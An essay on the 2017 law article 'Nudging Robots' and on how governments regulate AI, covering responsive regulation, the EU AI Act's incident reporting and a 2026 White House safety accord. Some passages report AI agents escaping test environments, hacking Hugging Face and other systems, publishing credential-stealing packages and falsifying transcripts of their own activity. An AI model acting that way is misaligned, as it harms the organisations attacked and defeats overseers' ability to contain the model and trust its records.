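# "Nudging Robots" and responsive regulation as a framework for governing AI

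## The 2017 article and the ideas it builds on

*Nudging Robots* (2017), by Michael Guihot, Anne Matthew and Nicolas Suzor, is a law article about how governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) when public regulators are short of resources and technology companies have grown powerful. The three worked in the law faculty of the Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane, Australia. They proposed that governments begin by influencing AI developers through expectations and signals, then work alongside the industry until they understand it well enough to regulate it, starting with its most dangerous areas. The proposal belongs to an older debate among scholars of regulation about how a government should deal with firms that it cannot control by command alone. One of the best-known theories in that debate is responsive regulation, under which a regulator should start with persuasion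 and become tougher or milder depending on how the firm behaves.

The authors dated "Nudging Robots" 28 July 2017 and posted it two weeks later on SSRN, an online archive of research papers. The Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment & Technology Law then published it in volume 20, issue 2 (Winter 2017), starting on page 385. The suggested citation in the law school's online repository has the wrong year, 2020, and some later works repeat the mistake, including Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*. The error matters because the authors were writing well before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021.

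AI policy in 2017 consisted mostly of reports, strategies and voluntary codes. In 2016 the US government had published a report on the future of AI and a companion plan for federally funded research. Both appear in the *AI and Robotics Masterlist* (2018), a reading list from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Canada, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union also had strategies, which, according to the conference paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, were meant to promote the development and sale of AI and so keep national economies competitive. Companies and engineering associations were writing principles and standards. Kaminski cites a count of 634 such non-binding sources on AI from before 2019.

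Few institutions had any power over developers. In November 2017 the British government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation with a budget of £9 million, but the innovation foundation Nesta pointed out that the government had given no details of the centre's powers. The European Union had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a binding law on personal data with a clause on automated decisions, but it would not apply until May 2018.

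### The argument in outline

Guihot and colleagues built their case in steps, each of which gives a reason for the one after it.

1. AI poses risks that warrant some regulation. The authors do not rest this on the fear that machines will one day threaten humanity's existence. Even if that fear comes to nothing, they hold, existing applications have caused enough concrete problems to justify concern.
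2. Public regulators have lost much of their capacity to control AI. Governments have fewer resources, technology companies have more power, and bodies other than governments now do much of the regulating.
3. Industry has filled the gap by regulating itself, through codes of practice and standards.
4. Regulators must take part all the same, and because their resources are scarce they need new and cheaper ways to act before harm occurs.
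5. Governments should therefore proceed in two steps. They should set expectations and send signals to developers, which the authors call "nudging". Regulators should then participate in the industry, gather knowledge, assess the risks and regulate the areas that pose the most risk first.

The most contestable step in the argument is from industry self-regulation to the need for public regulators. Someone could agree that governments are weak and still conclude that companies, which know the technology best, should continue to regulate themselves. "Nudging Robots" argues that the risks are too serious to leave to companies alone. *Governance of artificial intelligence* (Taeihagh, 2021), a survey that draws on the article repeatedly, gives reasons: nobody can be sure that companies will keep to voluntary principles, enforcement is uneven, and different guidelines can set different principles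 for the same technology. The survey also cites the article for one of the concrete risks, that care robots and networked medical devices collect personal and medical information which others could use for surveillance.

The two-step proposal requires regulators to know which risks are worst so that they can deal with those first, and the authors did not think regulators knew this yet. They offered an "initial" classification of risks, drawn from the existing literature, to direct further research.

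### Four terms from the theory of regulation

The argument depends on a handful of terms which have fairly settled meanings among lawyers.

*Command-and-control regulation* is what most people think of as regulation. Black (2002), in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, describes it as regulation by the state through legal rules backed by sanctions, often criminal ones. With a speed limit, for example, the government sets the number, the police measure drivers' speed, and drivers who exceed the limit pay a fine. It rests on the assumptions that the state can command, that only the state does so, and that its commands work. Black sorts the usual criticisms into four kinds of failure. Laws with penalties may be the wrong instrument for the problem. The government may know too little to find the cause of a problem or to notice when firms break the rules. Agencies may apply the rules badly.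 Finally, firms may have little motivation to comply, and regulators may have little motivation to serve the public. In the extreme case, called regulatory capture, the regulator serves the industry instead. The proposal in *Nudging Robots* mainly addresses the government's lack of knowledge. Black also cautions that critics of command and control often attack a straw man and that evidence is needed to judge how badly it performs, which applies to much writing on AI as well.

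*Soft law* covers codes, standards and guidelines that create expectations but can't be directly enforced. Suppose a trade association adopts a code under which its member shops take back unwanted goods within a month. A shop that refuses breaks no law, but its customers expect the refund and may go elsewhere. Company codes on AI were soft law of this type. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, defends soft law as a response to technologies that change faster than legislation can, and notes that in many industries it exists alongside binding law.

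*Decentered regulation* is regulation by many bodies, including companies and standards organizations, and not by government alone. The safety of an electric kettle is a familiar case. A standards organization writes the specification, a laboratory tests the product, and a retailer refuses to stock kettles without the test certificate, so that a good deal of regulating has happened before any official looks at one. Black finds five ideas at the core of this way of thinking:

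- Social problems have many interacting causes, which people understand only imperfectly.
- Knowledge and power lie scattered among many actors.
- Firms and other organizations go their own way, so that a rule may produce effects nobody intended, or none.
- Governments and the organizations they regulate depend on one another.
- The line between public and private bodies has blurred.

Guihot and colleagues use the idea of decentering for a narrower purpose than Black does. For them it is a large part of why governments have lost control of AI, and the remedy is for public regulators to re-enter the field and learn from those already in it. Black's account gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough. The familiar problem of information asymmetry is that an industry knows more about itself than the government does. Black goes further and argues that in a decentered world no single actor,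 industry included, has all the knowledge needed to solve a complex problem. If AI is like that, a regulator who learned everything the developers know would still need knowledge from others, such as the people who use the systems or are subject to their decisions.

*Ex ante regulation* acts before harm occurs, as a building inspector does by checking the wiring before a family moves in. A court that awards the family damages after a fire is acting ex post. Kaminski explains why many scholars prefer to regulate AI ex ante. Its harms tend to fall on many people at once, their causes are hard to prove in court, and some are still only risks of future injury when someone might want to sue. Lawsuits are therefore less effective at controlling them. But a regulator who acts early has to judge where harm will come from, which is largely why Guihot and colleagues want regulators to spend time with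 the industry first.

### Responsive regulation

In 1992 Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, published *Responsive Regulation*. The book addressed a long-running dispute about how inspectors should treat the firms they inspect. Some argued that regulators should punish violations, because companies obey the law only when breaking it costs them more than complying. Others argued that most managers want to do the right thing or can be persuaded to, and that starting with threats makes willing firms resentful. Persuasion alone fails against a firm that has deliberately decided to cheat, while a regulator who only punishes spends heavily on litigation and teaches firms to hide their problems.

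Ayres and Braithwaite answered that the regulator's response should depend on the firm's conduct. The regulator begins with persuasion, becomes tougher if the firm takes advantage, and relaxes again once the firm complies. A food inspector who finds a dirty kitchen, for example, explains what needs cleaning and considers fines or closure only if the kitchen is still dirty on the next visit. This approach requires a graded set of measures, which Ayres and Braithwaite drew as an "enforcement pyramid". In Roger Clarke's summary, the pyramid runs from education and guidance at the base to suspension and cancellation powers kept for serious or repeated breaches. The theory leaves plenty of room for industry to regulate itself, an idea Braithwaite had been developing since a 1982 article on "enforced self-regulation". But it relies on firms knowing that more intrusive regulation will follow if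 self-regulation fails.

### How far the article adopts responsive regulation

Guihot and colleagues recommend risk-based regulation, which directs rules and regulators' effort to the activities that pose the most risk, whatever a firm's past conduct. They do not propose responsive regulation as their scheme, and the term does not appear in their abstract, which sets the order of action by the size of the risk. In *Appeal Algorithmic Decisions*, Matthew, Guihot and Suzor (2018) said that their 2017 article outlines "a range of options for regulators and proposes a risk-based approach". By that description, responsive regulation is at most one of the options or part of the background. Other scholars have read the article similarly. Kaminski lists it with works that find risk regulation a good fit for AI, and Taeihagh cites it on "hybrid" governance, in which industry standards operate under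 public oversight.

Under both approaches, the regulator starts with mild measures and is expected to learn by dealing with the regulated firms. The approaches differ on what should make a regulator act more firmly. A risk-based regulator would go first to a careful company building a very dangerous system, before a careless one whose product can do little damage. A responsive regulator would be gentle with the careful company for as long as it cooperated, and would get tougher with the careless one. The two steps in the abstract also leave out something that Ayres and Braithwaite thought essential, a stated penalty for firms that ignore the government's signals. A government could combine the approaches, using risk to decide where to look and conduct to decide how firmly to act, but that goes beyond the proposal as "Nudging Robots" summarizes it.

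Their 2018 paper applies the risk-based approach to legal decision-making, which the article had already discussed. They wrote it for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, which was preparing a report on AI for the Commonwealth Science Council, and attached *Nudging Robots* to it. They explained that regulators should be alert to the range of risks that specific applications of AI pose and should choose strategies to suit each. Using AI in legal decision-making is attractive partly because it might make decisions more consistent and transparent and less open to ideological bias. But they judged that AI was poor at exercising discretion and at weighing the social consequences of a decision. They were relying largely on studies of legal expert systems, some of them decades old, and wrote before today's language models existed. They were wary even of consistency, because a system that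 only advises a human official can still set a standard that the official finds difficult to depart from, including in cases where the legislature intended some flexibility.

Matthew and colleagues recommended that humans take part in any decision with legal effects, as Article 22 of the GDPR implies, though they were unsure how well that rule would work. They expected that algorithms would often be impossible to explain, which makes appeals harder to conduct, so they wanted the designers of an appeal process to start with the design of the original decision. Much of this is firmer than a nudge. The requirement for human involvement also depends on the type of decision rather than the agency's conduct, so even an agency with a spotless record would have to meet it.

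The regulated party in this example is often the government itself, since the authors had in mind public regulators that use algorithms to make their own decisions. They wanted each regulator to offer a clear way to challenge a decision internally or have a human review it before the case went further. They advised against creating a central authority to hear all such challenges, arguing that AI was spreading into so many parts of society that the authority would soon have to be "a ministry for everything".

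## Why public regulators lag behind AI developers, and how later scholars used the argument

Guihot and colleagues blamed governments' loss of control over AI on slow rulemaking, scarce public money, powerful companies and the spread of regulation to private bodies. In their abstract, they did not rank these causes but wrote "whatever the reason" and then discussed what regulators should do.

The right remedy depends on why regulators lag, though. Regulators who lack knowledge can gain some by spending time with developers, as the article recommends, but those who lack legal power need a new statute. If officials have both but would rather leave the industry alone, more contact with it may do nothing, or make them even more reluctant to regulate.

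### Laws that come late and laws that miss

British law on self-driving cars shows how long careful legislation can take. In 2018 the government asked two law commissions to study the subject. They reported in January 2022, ministers put a bill to Parliament in November 2023, and the Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Stamp's *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* (2025) recommends the Act as a model for other technologies, because companies must supply information and meet safety standards before they get permission to put their vehicles on public roads. However, the Act took six years to produce and covers only self-driving vehicles.

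Taeihagh cites the 2017 article for the point that regulators who cannot keep up with a technology write laws too general to control it. Lawmakers may also leave programmers' duties vague on purpose, so that programmers can keep experimenting with their code and improving it, but vague duties make it easier for programmers to escape responsibility for what the software does.

Governments can also act quickly and still overlook serious problems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues discuss deepfakes, realistic fake videos and images made with AI. Deepfakes emerged in 2017. Virginia banned nonconsensual deepfake pornography in the summer of 2019, and California and China passed their own bans that autumn. Two years is fast for legislation, but lawmakers focused on the most conspicuous uses, forged pornography and political deception. Fake text got less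 attention, though it may prove more useful for propaganda. Liu and colleagues argue that when governments regulate AI one application at a time, they tend to respond to publicity rather than the severity of the problem. If they are right, faster legislation would solve only part of the problem that Guihot and colleagues described.

### Money, expertise and information

Guihot and colleagues wrote of "dwindling" government resources, a claim that is easier to defend if it means resources relative to those of the companies being regulated. A regulator whose budget doubles still falls behind if the companies it oversees spend ten times as much as before. Taeihagh, citing them, names Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple as companies with huge advantages over governments in resources and information. Banks, as well as technology companies, compete for engineers. Skeete reports in *The ‘AI problem’*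 (2019) that engineers made up about a third of the 33,000 staff at Goldman Sachs.

Information asymmetry is harder to fix with money. Skeete illustrates it with the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, which involved no advanced AI. Regulators in the United States and the European Union tested diesel cars under published standard conditions. The engine's control unit, designed by the supplier Bosch, used data such as elapsed time, distance travelled and steering angle to detect whether the car was being tested. If it was not, the software disabled the emission controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as Volkswagen had stated.

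A premium car contains more than 100 million lines of code, and an inspector who measures only the exhaust in a laboratory has almost no chance of finding a few lines that switch off the emissions controls. The researchers who examined the control unit got full access with help from hobbyists who modify engine settings to make their cars faster. The regulators had the authority to set limits and impose heavy fines, but they lacked knowledge that the company was deliberately keeping from them.

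Developers also lack some of the knowledge that regulators need to govern AI. Taeihagh and Skeete both point out that even specialists often cannot explain how a machine-learning system got from its inputs to a particular result. A regulator who knew everything a developer knows would still be unable to answer some of the most important questions about safety. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) catalog the technical work that remains. They argue that governing AI well requires, among other things, reliable ways to evaluate models, give outsiders access to them and verify developers' claims about them. Many of these tools don't exist yet or don't work well enough. For example, policymakers have taken up the idea of watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, but it is unclear whether current methods can do what policymakers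 want.

Banking shows that governments can regain some of the information they have lost. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators decided they could no longer rely on banks' internal risk management systems. Skeete describes American and European moves to make firms report all their trades in listed securities, including the many made off public exchanges. Regulators could have asked for much of this information earlier but were unwilling to until the crisis, so the information asymmetry had been partly a political choice.

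### Four resources and a care robot

Taeihagh also cites the article to support the claim that the "four governing resources" governments have traditionally relied on are too weak to manage the risks of AI. Taeihagh does not name the four, but they are probably those on the best-known list of this kind, by the British political scientist Christopher Hood: information, authority, money and organization. In Hood's scheme, information comes from a government's position at the center of society, which lets it collect and spread facts. Authority is the legal power to demand, forbid and permit. Money pays for things and can buy cooperation. Organization means the government's own staff, buildings and equipment. The list fits the article's argument well, since Guihot and colleagues held that companies know more than regulators, that the power to regulate has spread to other bodies, that public funds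 are short and that regulatory capacity has not grown with the technology.

One harm the article raises, surveillance through care robots and networked medical devices, shows what a regulator would need each resource for. Suppose a regulator hears that a robot helping elderly people at home is sending recordings of them to an advertising company.

The regulator most urgently needs to find out what the robot's sensors pick up, what the robot stores, where the data goes and who buys it. The manufacturer knows most of this, and the people in the recordings probably know none of it. A laboratory test would not be enough, because a robot could be programmed to behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were. The regulator would therefore have to monitor the robot's data traffic in ordinary homes and compare it with the code.

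The regulator needs authority to see the code. Data protection law may give it some, but developers often keep their algorithms secret to protect trade secrets and prevent cyberattacks, and intellectual property law helps them do so. If the advertising company is in another country, the regulator may have no power over it.

With money, a regulator could hire engineers who can read the code and buy robots to test. A public health service that buys thousands of robots could also make privacy a condition of the contract, without waiting for a new law. The regulator also needs an organization that can keep the work going. Skeete notes that changing a machine's hardware takes visible effort, whereas a few added lines of code can change what it does. A robot that passed inspection in March may behave differently after an update in April, so someone has to keep inspecting robots after they are sold.

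If the regulator had all four, it could write fairly precise rules. Taeihagh describes proposals to build data protection into robots, so that they blur faces, delete recordings after a fixed period and limit what they share with third parties. This approach works less well for rules that require judgment. A designer can program a robot to stop recording in the bathroom, but someone still has to decide what it should do when a person falls there and cannot get up.

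### What regulators knew in 2026

Guihot and colleagues called AI development "relatively unregulated" in 2017. That no longer described the European Union in 2026, where the AI Act was in force. The Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. This duty directly addresses the information asymmetry, because a regulator cannot investigate a danger it does not know about.

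Incident reporting under the EU AI Act has worked unevenly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in May 2026, agents run by OpenAI flooded RubyGems, a public package registry for the programming language Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 active agents took part in the attack, and some falsified the transcripts of their own activity. OpenAI reported that incident and disclosed it publicly. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

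The Institute for Law & AI thinks legal uncertainty may explain part of the difference. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" here appears to mean physical objects, which would leave out most cyberattacks. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The definition is a small example of the lag that Guihot and colleagues had in mind, although the Act was meant to end that lag.

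The Commission has tried to fix the definition by interpreting it. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, as does a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed, but neither binds the courts. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, since it essentially covers models on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part, and this made the case for a duty to report clearer.

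The AI Office therefore lacked knowledge about the RubyGems incident at least partly because its legal power was unclear. Closer contact with the industry, which the article proposes, might have helped a little. An official who talked to OpenAI every week could have heard about the incident informally, but OpenAI would still have decided what to mention. A clear duty to report takes that decision away from the company. The institute recommends that the AI Office confirm in its guidelines that attacks by a model count, and settle whether near misses do. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions over incidents they report themselves, as aviation regulators do, which would make developers more willing to report.

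The Commission can amend the guidelines without new legislation. If it leaves them unchanged now that the gap is public, it will be hard to blame ignorance. Officials have ordinary political reasons to hold back. One condition Stamp finds in studies of companies such as Uber and Google is consumer demand. People like the products, and a regulator who restricts them may be unpopular.

California's regulators mainly lack legal power. The state's law on frontier AI defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require that physical harm has already occurred. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. A developer who does report has to give little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description. State officials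 evidently know this is a problem, because an executive order has told them to recommend amendments, including a broader definition of reportable incidents. The institute proposes going further by letting the state's emergency services office compel records and testimony and examine the systems involved.

Britain offers evidence that a government can close part of the knowledge gap. In 2023 it founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which has tested leading developers' models itself, in some cases before their release. The government can therefore learn something about what these models can do without relying only on the developers' accounts. But it set the institute up to do research, not to regulate, so the institute cannot order a company to reduce a danger it finds.

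### How other scholars have used the article

Scholars have used *Nudging Robots* more for the problems it identifies than for the solution it proposes, at least in the works traced here. Taeihagh's survey is the fullest example. Its discussion of AI governance and its difficulties cites the article nine times, mostly for problems: traditional policy tools that no longer suffice, companies that know more than governments, vague laws, inconsistent guidelines, surveillance, and the danger that regulators who depend on developers' expertise will end up serving them. The survey comes closest to the proposed solution when it cites the article on hybrid governance and on governments' need for new ways to acquire information, but none of the nine citations concerns nudging.

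Skeete uses the article more surprisingly. Skeete's paper is about why regulators have trouble with software, which is close to the article's main subject, yet it cites the article for the possible threat to humanity from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, and for the risk from autonomous weapons. Guihot and colleagues took care not to rest their case on threats to humanity's existence, so a reader who knew the article only from Skeete would get a misleading idea of it.

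Liu and colleagues' use of "Nudging Robots" is closer to its proposed remedy. They criticize regulators and scholars for dealing with AI one application at a time, and in a footnote they mention the paper and an earlier article by the American lawyer Matthew Scherer as exceptions that look at AI regulation more generally. Kaminski's citation, on risk regulation, also concerns the remedy. Reuel and colleagues list "Nudging Robots" in the references of their technical paper on governance. The revised version of their paper came out in 2025, eight years after "Nudging Robots" appeared.

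These few works are limited evidence of the article's influence. By July 2026, SSRN had recorded 1,155 downloads of the preprint and 5,433 views of its abstract, but those figures measure interest rather than agreement.

The diagnosis is now widely shared, but those who share it disagree about what should follow. Much like Guihot and colleagues, Thierer, in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, describes a US Congress that cannot keep pace and agencies that are overwhelmed, and expects little to change. Thierer says soft law and other decentralized methods are already filling the gap. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, argue that general legal principles are not enough because AI is too opaque, too autonomous and too great a risk to whole systems. They want rules specific to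 the technology. Stamp also starts from companies' superior information and regulators' thin resources, but concludes that legislatures should set companies' duties in law before the products go on sale, whereas Guihot and colleagues would have regulators learn from the industry first.

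## Nudging developers and working alongside them

Guihot and colleagues propose nudging developers first and then making contact with the industry. Their abstract doesn't link either step to a particular agency or program. This order suits a government with little money and few engineers, because officials can publish an expectation long before they can judge whether a given system is safe.

For instance, a health ministry worried about care robots might announce that it expects manufacturers to delete recordings of patients within 30 days and will review the matter in a year. The announcement would cost almost nothing, and the ministry's staff could spend the year with manufacturers, watching how they test the robots and what the robots store. They might learn that most recordings are useless after an hour, but that the engineers who improve fall detection need some of them for months. The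 ministry could use that knowledge to write a better rule than its original 30 days. Officials who know little about an industry can only guess at what to expect of it, so they will probably have to revise their expectations as they learn.

### Two meanings of nudging

In the article, "nudging" means any influence that a government exerts on developers through expectations and signals. Most people know the word from *Nudge* (2008), in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use it more narrowly. Their kind of nudge steers people in a predictable direction by changing the setting in which they choose, without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, moving fruit to the front of a canteen counter is a nudge in their sense, but doubling the price of cake is not.

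The two definitions give different answers for several things a government might do about AI.

| Government action | Nudging in the article's sense? | A nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes principles for safe AI | Yes, it sets expectations | Yes, if nothing depends on following them |
| Buys only robots that delete their recordings | Yes, if it wants to influence what manufacturers build | No, if the government is a large customer |
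| Threatens to legislate | Yes, it sends a signal | No, if companies believe the threat |
| Signs a voluntary agreement with companies | Yes, it sets expectations jointly with them | Only if a company can refuse or leave at little cost |

The effectiveness of the purchasing requirement depends on how much the customer buys. If a health service buys half of all care robots, a manufacturer that rejects its terms loses access to half the market, whereas a manufacturer can ignore the terms of a service that buys one robot in a thousand.

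A credible threat fails the stricter test because it works by changing incentives. Suppose better testing would cost a developer $10 million, and the government warns that unless testing improves, it will pass a law that would cost the developer $100 million. If the developer's managers think that skipping the better testing raises the chance of the law by one percentage point, the expected cost of skipping it is $1 million, so they will skip it. If they think it raises the chance by 30 points, the expected cost is $30 million, and testing is cheaper. The two costs are equal at 10 points. A threat that the managers don't believe doesn't change the developer's incentives, but it also gives them no reason to improve testing.

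The calculation depends on how much the developer's own conduct changes the chance of a law. When a government threatens a whole industry, one company's conduct may make very little difference, because it cannot prevent a law prompted by other companies' carelessness.

The difference in meaning affects which evidence is relevant. Automatic enrollment in pension plans is a well-known success for nudges in the narrow sense, because many workers stay in the plan rather than make the effort to leave. A developer with a legal department and millions of dollars at stake is much less likely to adopt a safety practice because it was the default on a form. Little of the research on pensions and canteens therefore applies to the first step, and evidence for it has to come from how companies respond to governments.

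### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a current example of a voluntary agreement. President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company, which news reports list as xAI in September and as SpaceX in December. The administration was under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

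Companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, should set up four layers of control under the Accord, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems.
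2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The September text gave no dates, but on 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee's deadline is softer, as the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The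 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

A company that misses these dates breaks no new rule, because the Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. It might also face the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against businesses that deceive the public. When companies made similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a commentary from the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could enforce them. The same reasoning could apply to the Accord. A company that publicly promised to hire an auditor by December and never did would be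 a fairly clear case, but deception would be hard to prove if a company had only "aimed" to hold a board meeting.

The measures are unlikely to become law. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn them into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls this a vague reference that keeps a tougher regime possible. On the day of the signing, however, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported. The Accord therefore comes close to meeting Thaler and Sunstein's test on incentives, but only because ignoring it has so few consequences.

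The Biden administration sent a firmer signal in 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was coming. Biden signed the order that October, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2023 promises were weaker on auditing. The journalists O'Brien and Miller reported that some of them called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 companies at least have a deadline for hiring an auditor, although each company hires its own.

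The Accord does less for the second step, in which regulators learn about the industry. The auditors report to the company's own directors, and neither the four layers nor the December dates require anyone to send the findings to the government. Officials may learn something from meetings like the one on 3 December, but the companies can choose what to tell them there.

None of the deadlines had passed in early December 2026, so nobody could yet tell whether the Accord had changed anything. When signatories hire auditors, that will be weak evidence of change, because a company can hire one without altering how it trains or releases a model. A release that a company delayed or changed because of an auditor's finding would be much stronger evidence. Comparing the signatories with large technology companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, would also help. If those companies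 adopted the same controls in the same months, something other than the Accord was probably responsible.

A fall in reported incidents doesn't necessarily mean that a developer's models have become safer. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. If it reported none in 2027, its models might be better contained, or its staff might be searching less thoroughly for incidents. An auditor with access to the company's logs could find out which.

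### Evidence on anticipated regulation

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The review found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and that companies had made the work more professional and routine, but that staff often still lacked training, expertise and support from their organizations. It recommends, among other things, that policymakers use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to get companies to build up their capacity for this work.

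This resembles the first step in *Nudging Robots*, except that companies here expect actual regulation. A company that expects a law whatever it does has a simpler motive than one hoping to avert it. It prepares early because hiring and training people in a hurry costs more, and it need not worry that careless rivals will spoil its efforts.

The studies cannot establish how strong this effect is. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies used controlled experiments. An interviewee can report that a coming law persuaded the board to fund a safety team, but the researcher cannot observe what the board would have done without the law. The sample is also geographically uneven, with 130 studies including participants from the United States and only nine including any from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research,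 and Microsoft has its own interest in how governments regulate AI.

Deng and colleagues also want regulators to prioritize substantive accountability over procedural compliance. By that standard, the December deadlines are a modest beginning, because most are for companies to set up a body or announce a plan.

### When competition rewards ignoring the signal

Critics can object that soft signals, such as published expectations, fail when companies profit from ignoring them. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and each could spend two more months on safety tests. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it loses two months of sales and perhaps some customers for good. Each may release at once even if both would prefer that both wait, because a published expectation doesn't change what a developer loses by waiting alone.

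One reply is that rivals can sign an agreement together, as they did in September. A company can safely wait if it trusts the others to wait too, and outside auditors could give it reason to trust them. The auditors would have to apply a common standard and publish enough for rivals to see who had complied. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so this could happen, but the Accord does nothing about competitors who never signed.

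Public opinion may also give AI companies a financial reason to be careful. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought that slowing AI development would be good. But people with these worries may not stop being customers.

Events at OpenAI support the objection. Basu recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that executives had dismissed staff warnings about safety months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had people who saw the danger but nobody who could make the executives listen. An internal team and an auditor will not change that unless the board is willing to overrule management. The objection is therefore largely correct about signals that carry no consequences if ignored,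 but it is weaker against the signal of a coming law, which would also bind a company's rivals.

### Close contact and regulatory capture

The second step invites a different objection, that regulators who work alongside an industry will end up serving it. Such capture can happen without bribes, because officials who depend on developers' goodwill for information will hesitate to offend them, and some may hope to work for them later.

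Keeping officials away from companies would not remove the danger, because industries have other ways to gain influence. The Straits Times reported that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual donations received in 2025 by MAGA Inc., a political action committee supporting Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave a combined $25 million. The donations do not show that anyone weakened the Accord in return, but they do show that a company can seek influence at the top of a government without having inspectors in its offices. A regulator that stayed away would face the same political pressure and know less about the companies it regulates.

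*Responsive Regulation*, by Ayres and Braithwaite, offers a better answer to the risk of capture. It proposes giving a public interest group access to the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the right to take the firm to court if the regulator will not. A critic would then be able to see when an official goes easy on a company. Applied to AI, this would mean showing auditors' reports to an organization that neither the company nor the government controls. Publishing the reports in full would be unwise, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help other attackers, so the government would have to choose and vet the groups. Because it could choose friendly ones, the remedy reduces the risk of capture but doesn't eliminate it.

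### Buying oversight from private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that private firms licensed by the government do most of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, a company the scheme would cover. They first published the idea in 2019. They argue that governments find it very hard to translate legal requirements into technical ones, and that when governments leave this work to industry, private parties end up making value judgments that people accountable to the public should make, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency.

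In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions for banks that use AI. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that they can achieve the outcome, and the government audits them afterwards. The law requires each bank to hire one of these regulators, which can write requirements, monitor the bank and penalize violations. The regulator might build AI tools to sample the bank's transactions automatically. Private regulators compete for clients, and Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better tools than governments would build.

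The Accord also relies on outside auditors that the company pays, but its signatories volunteered, the auditors need no license, and no public body has set the outcome they must secure.

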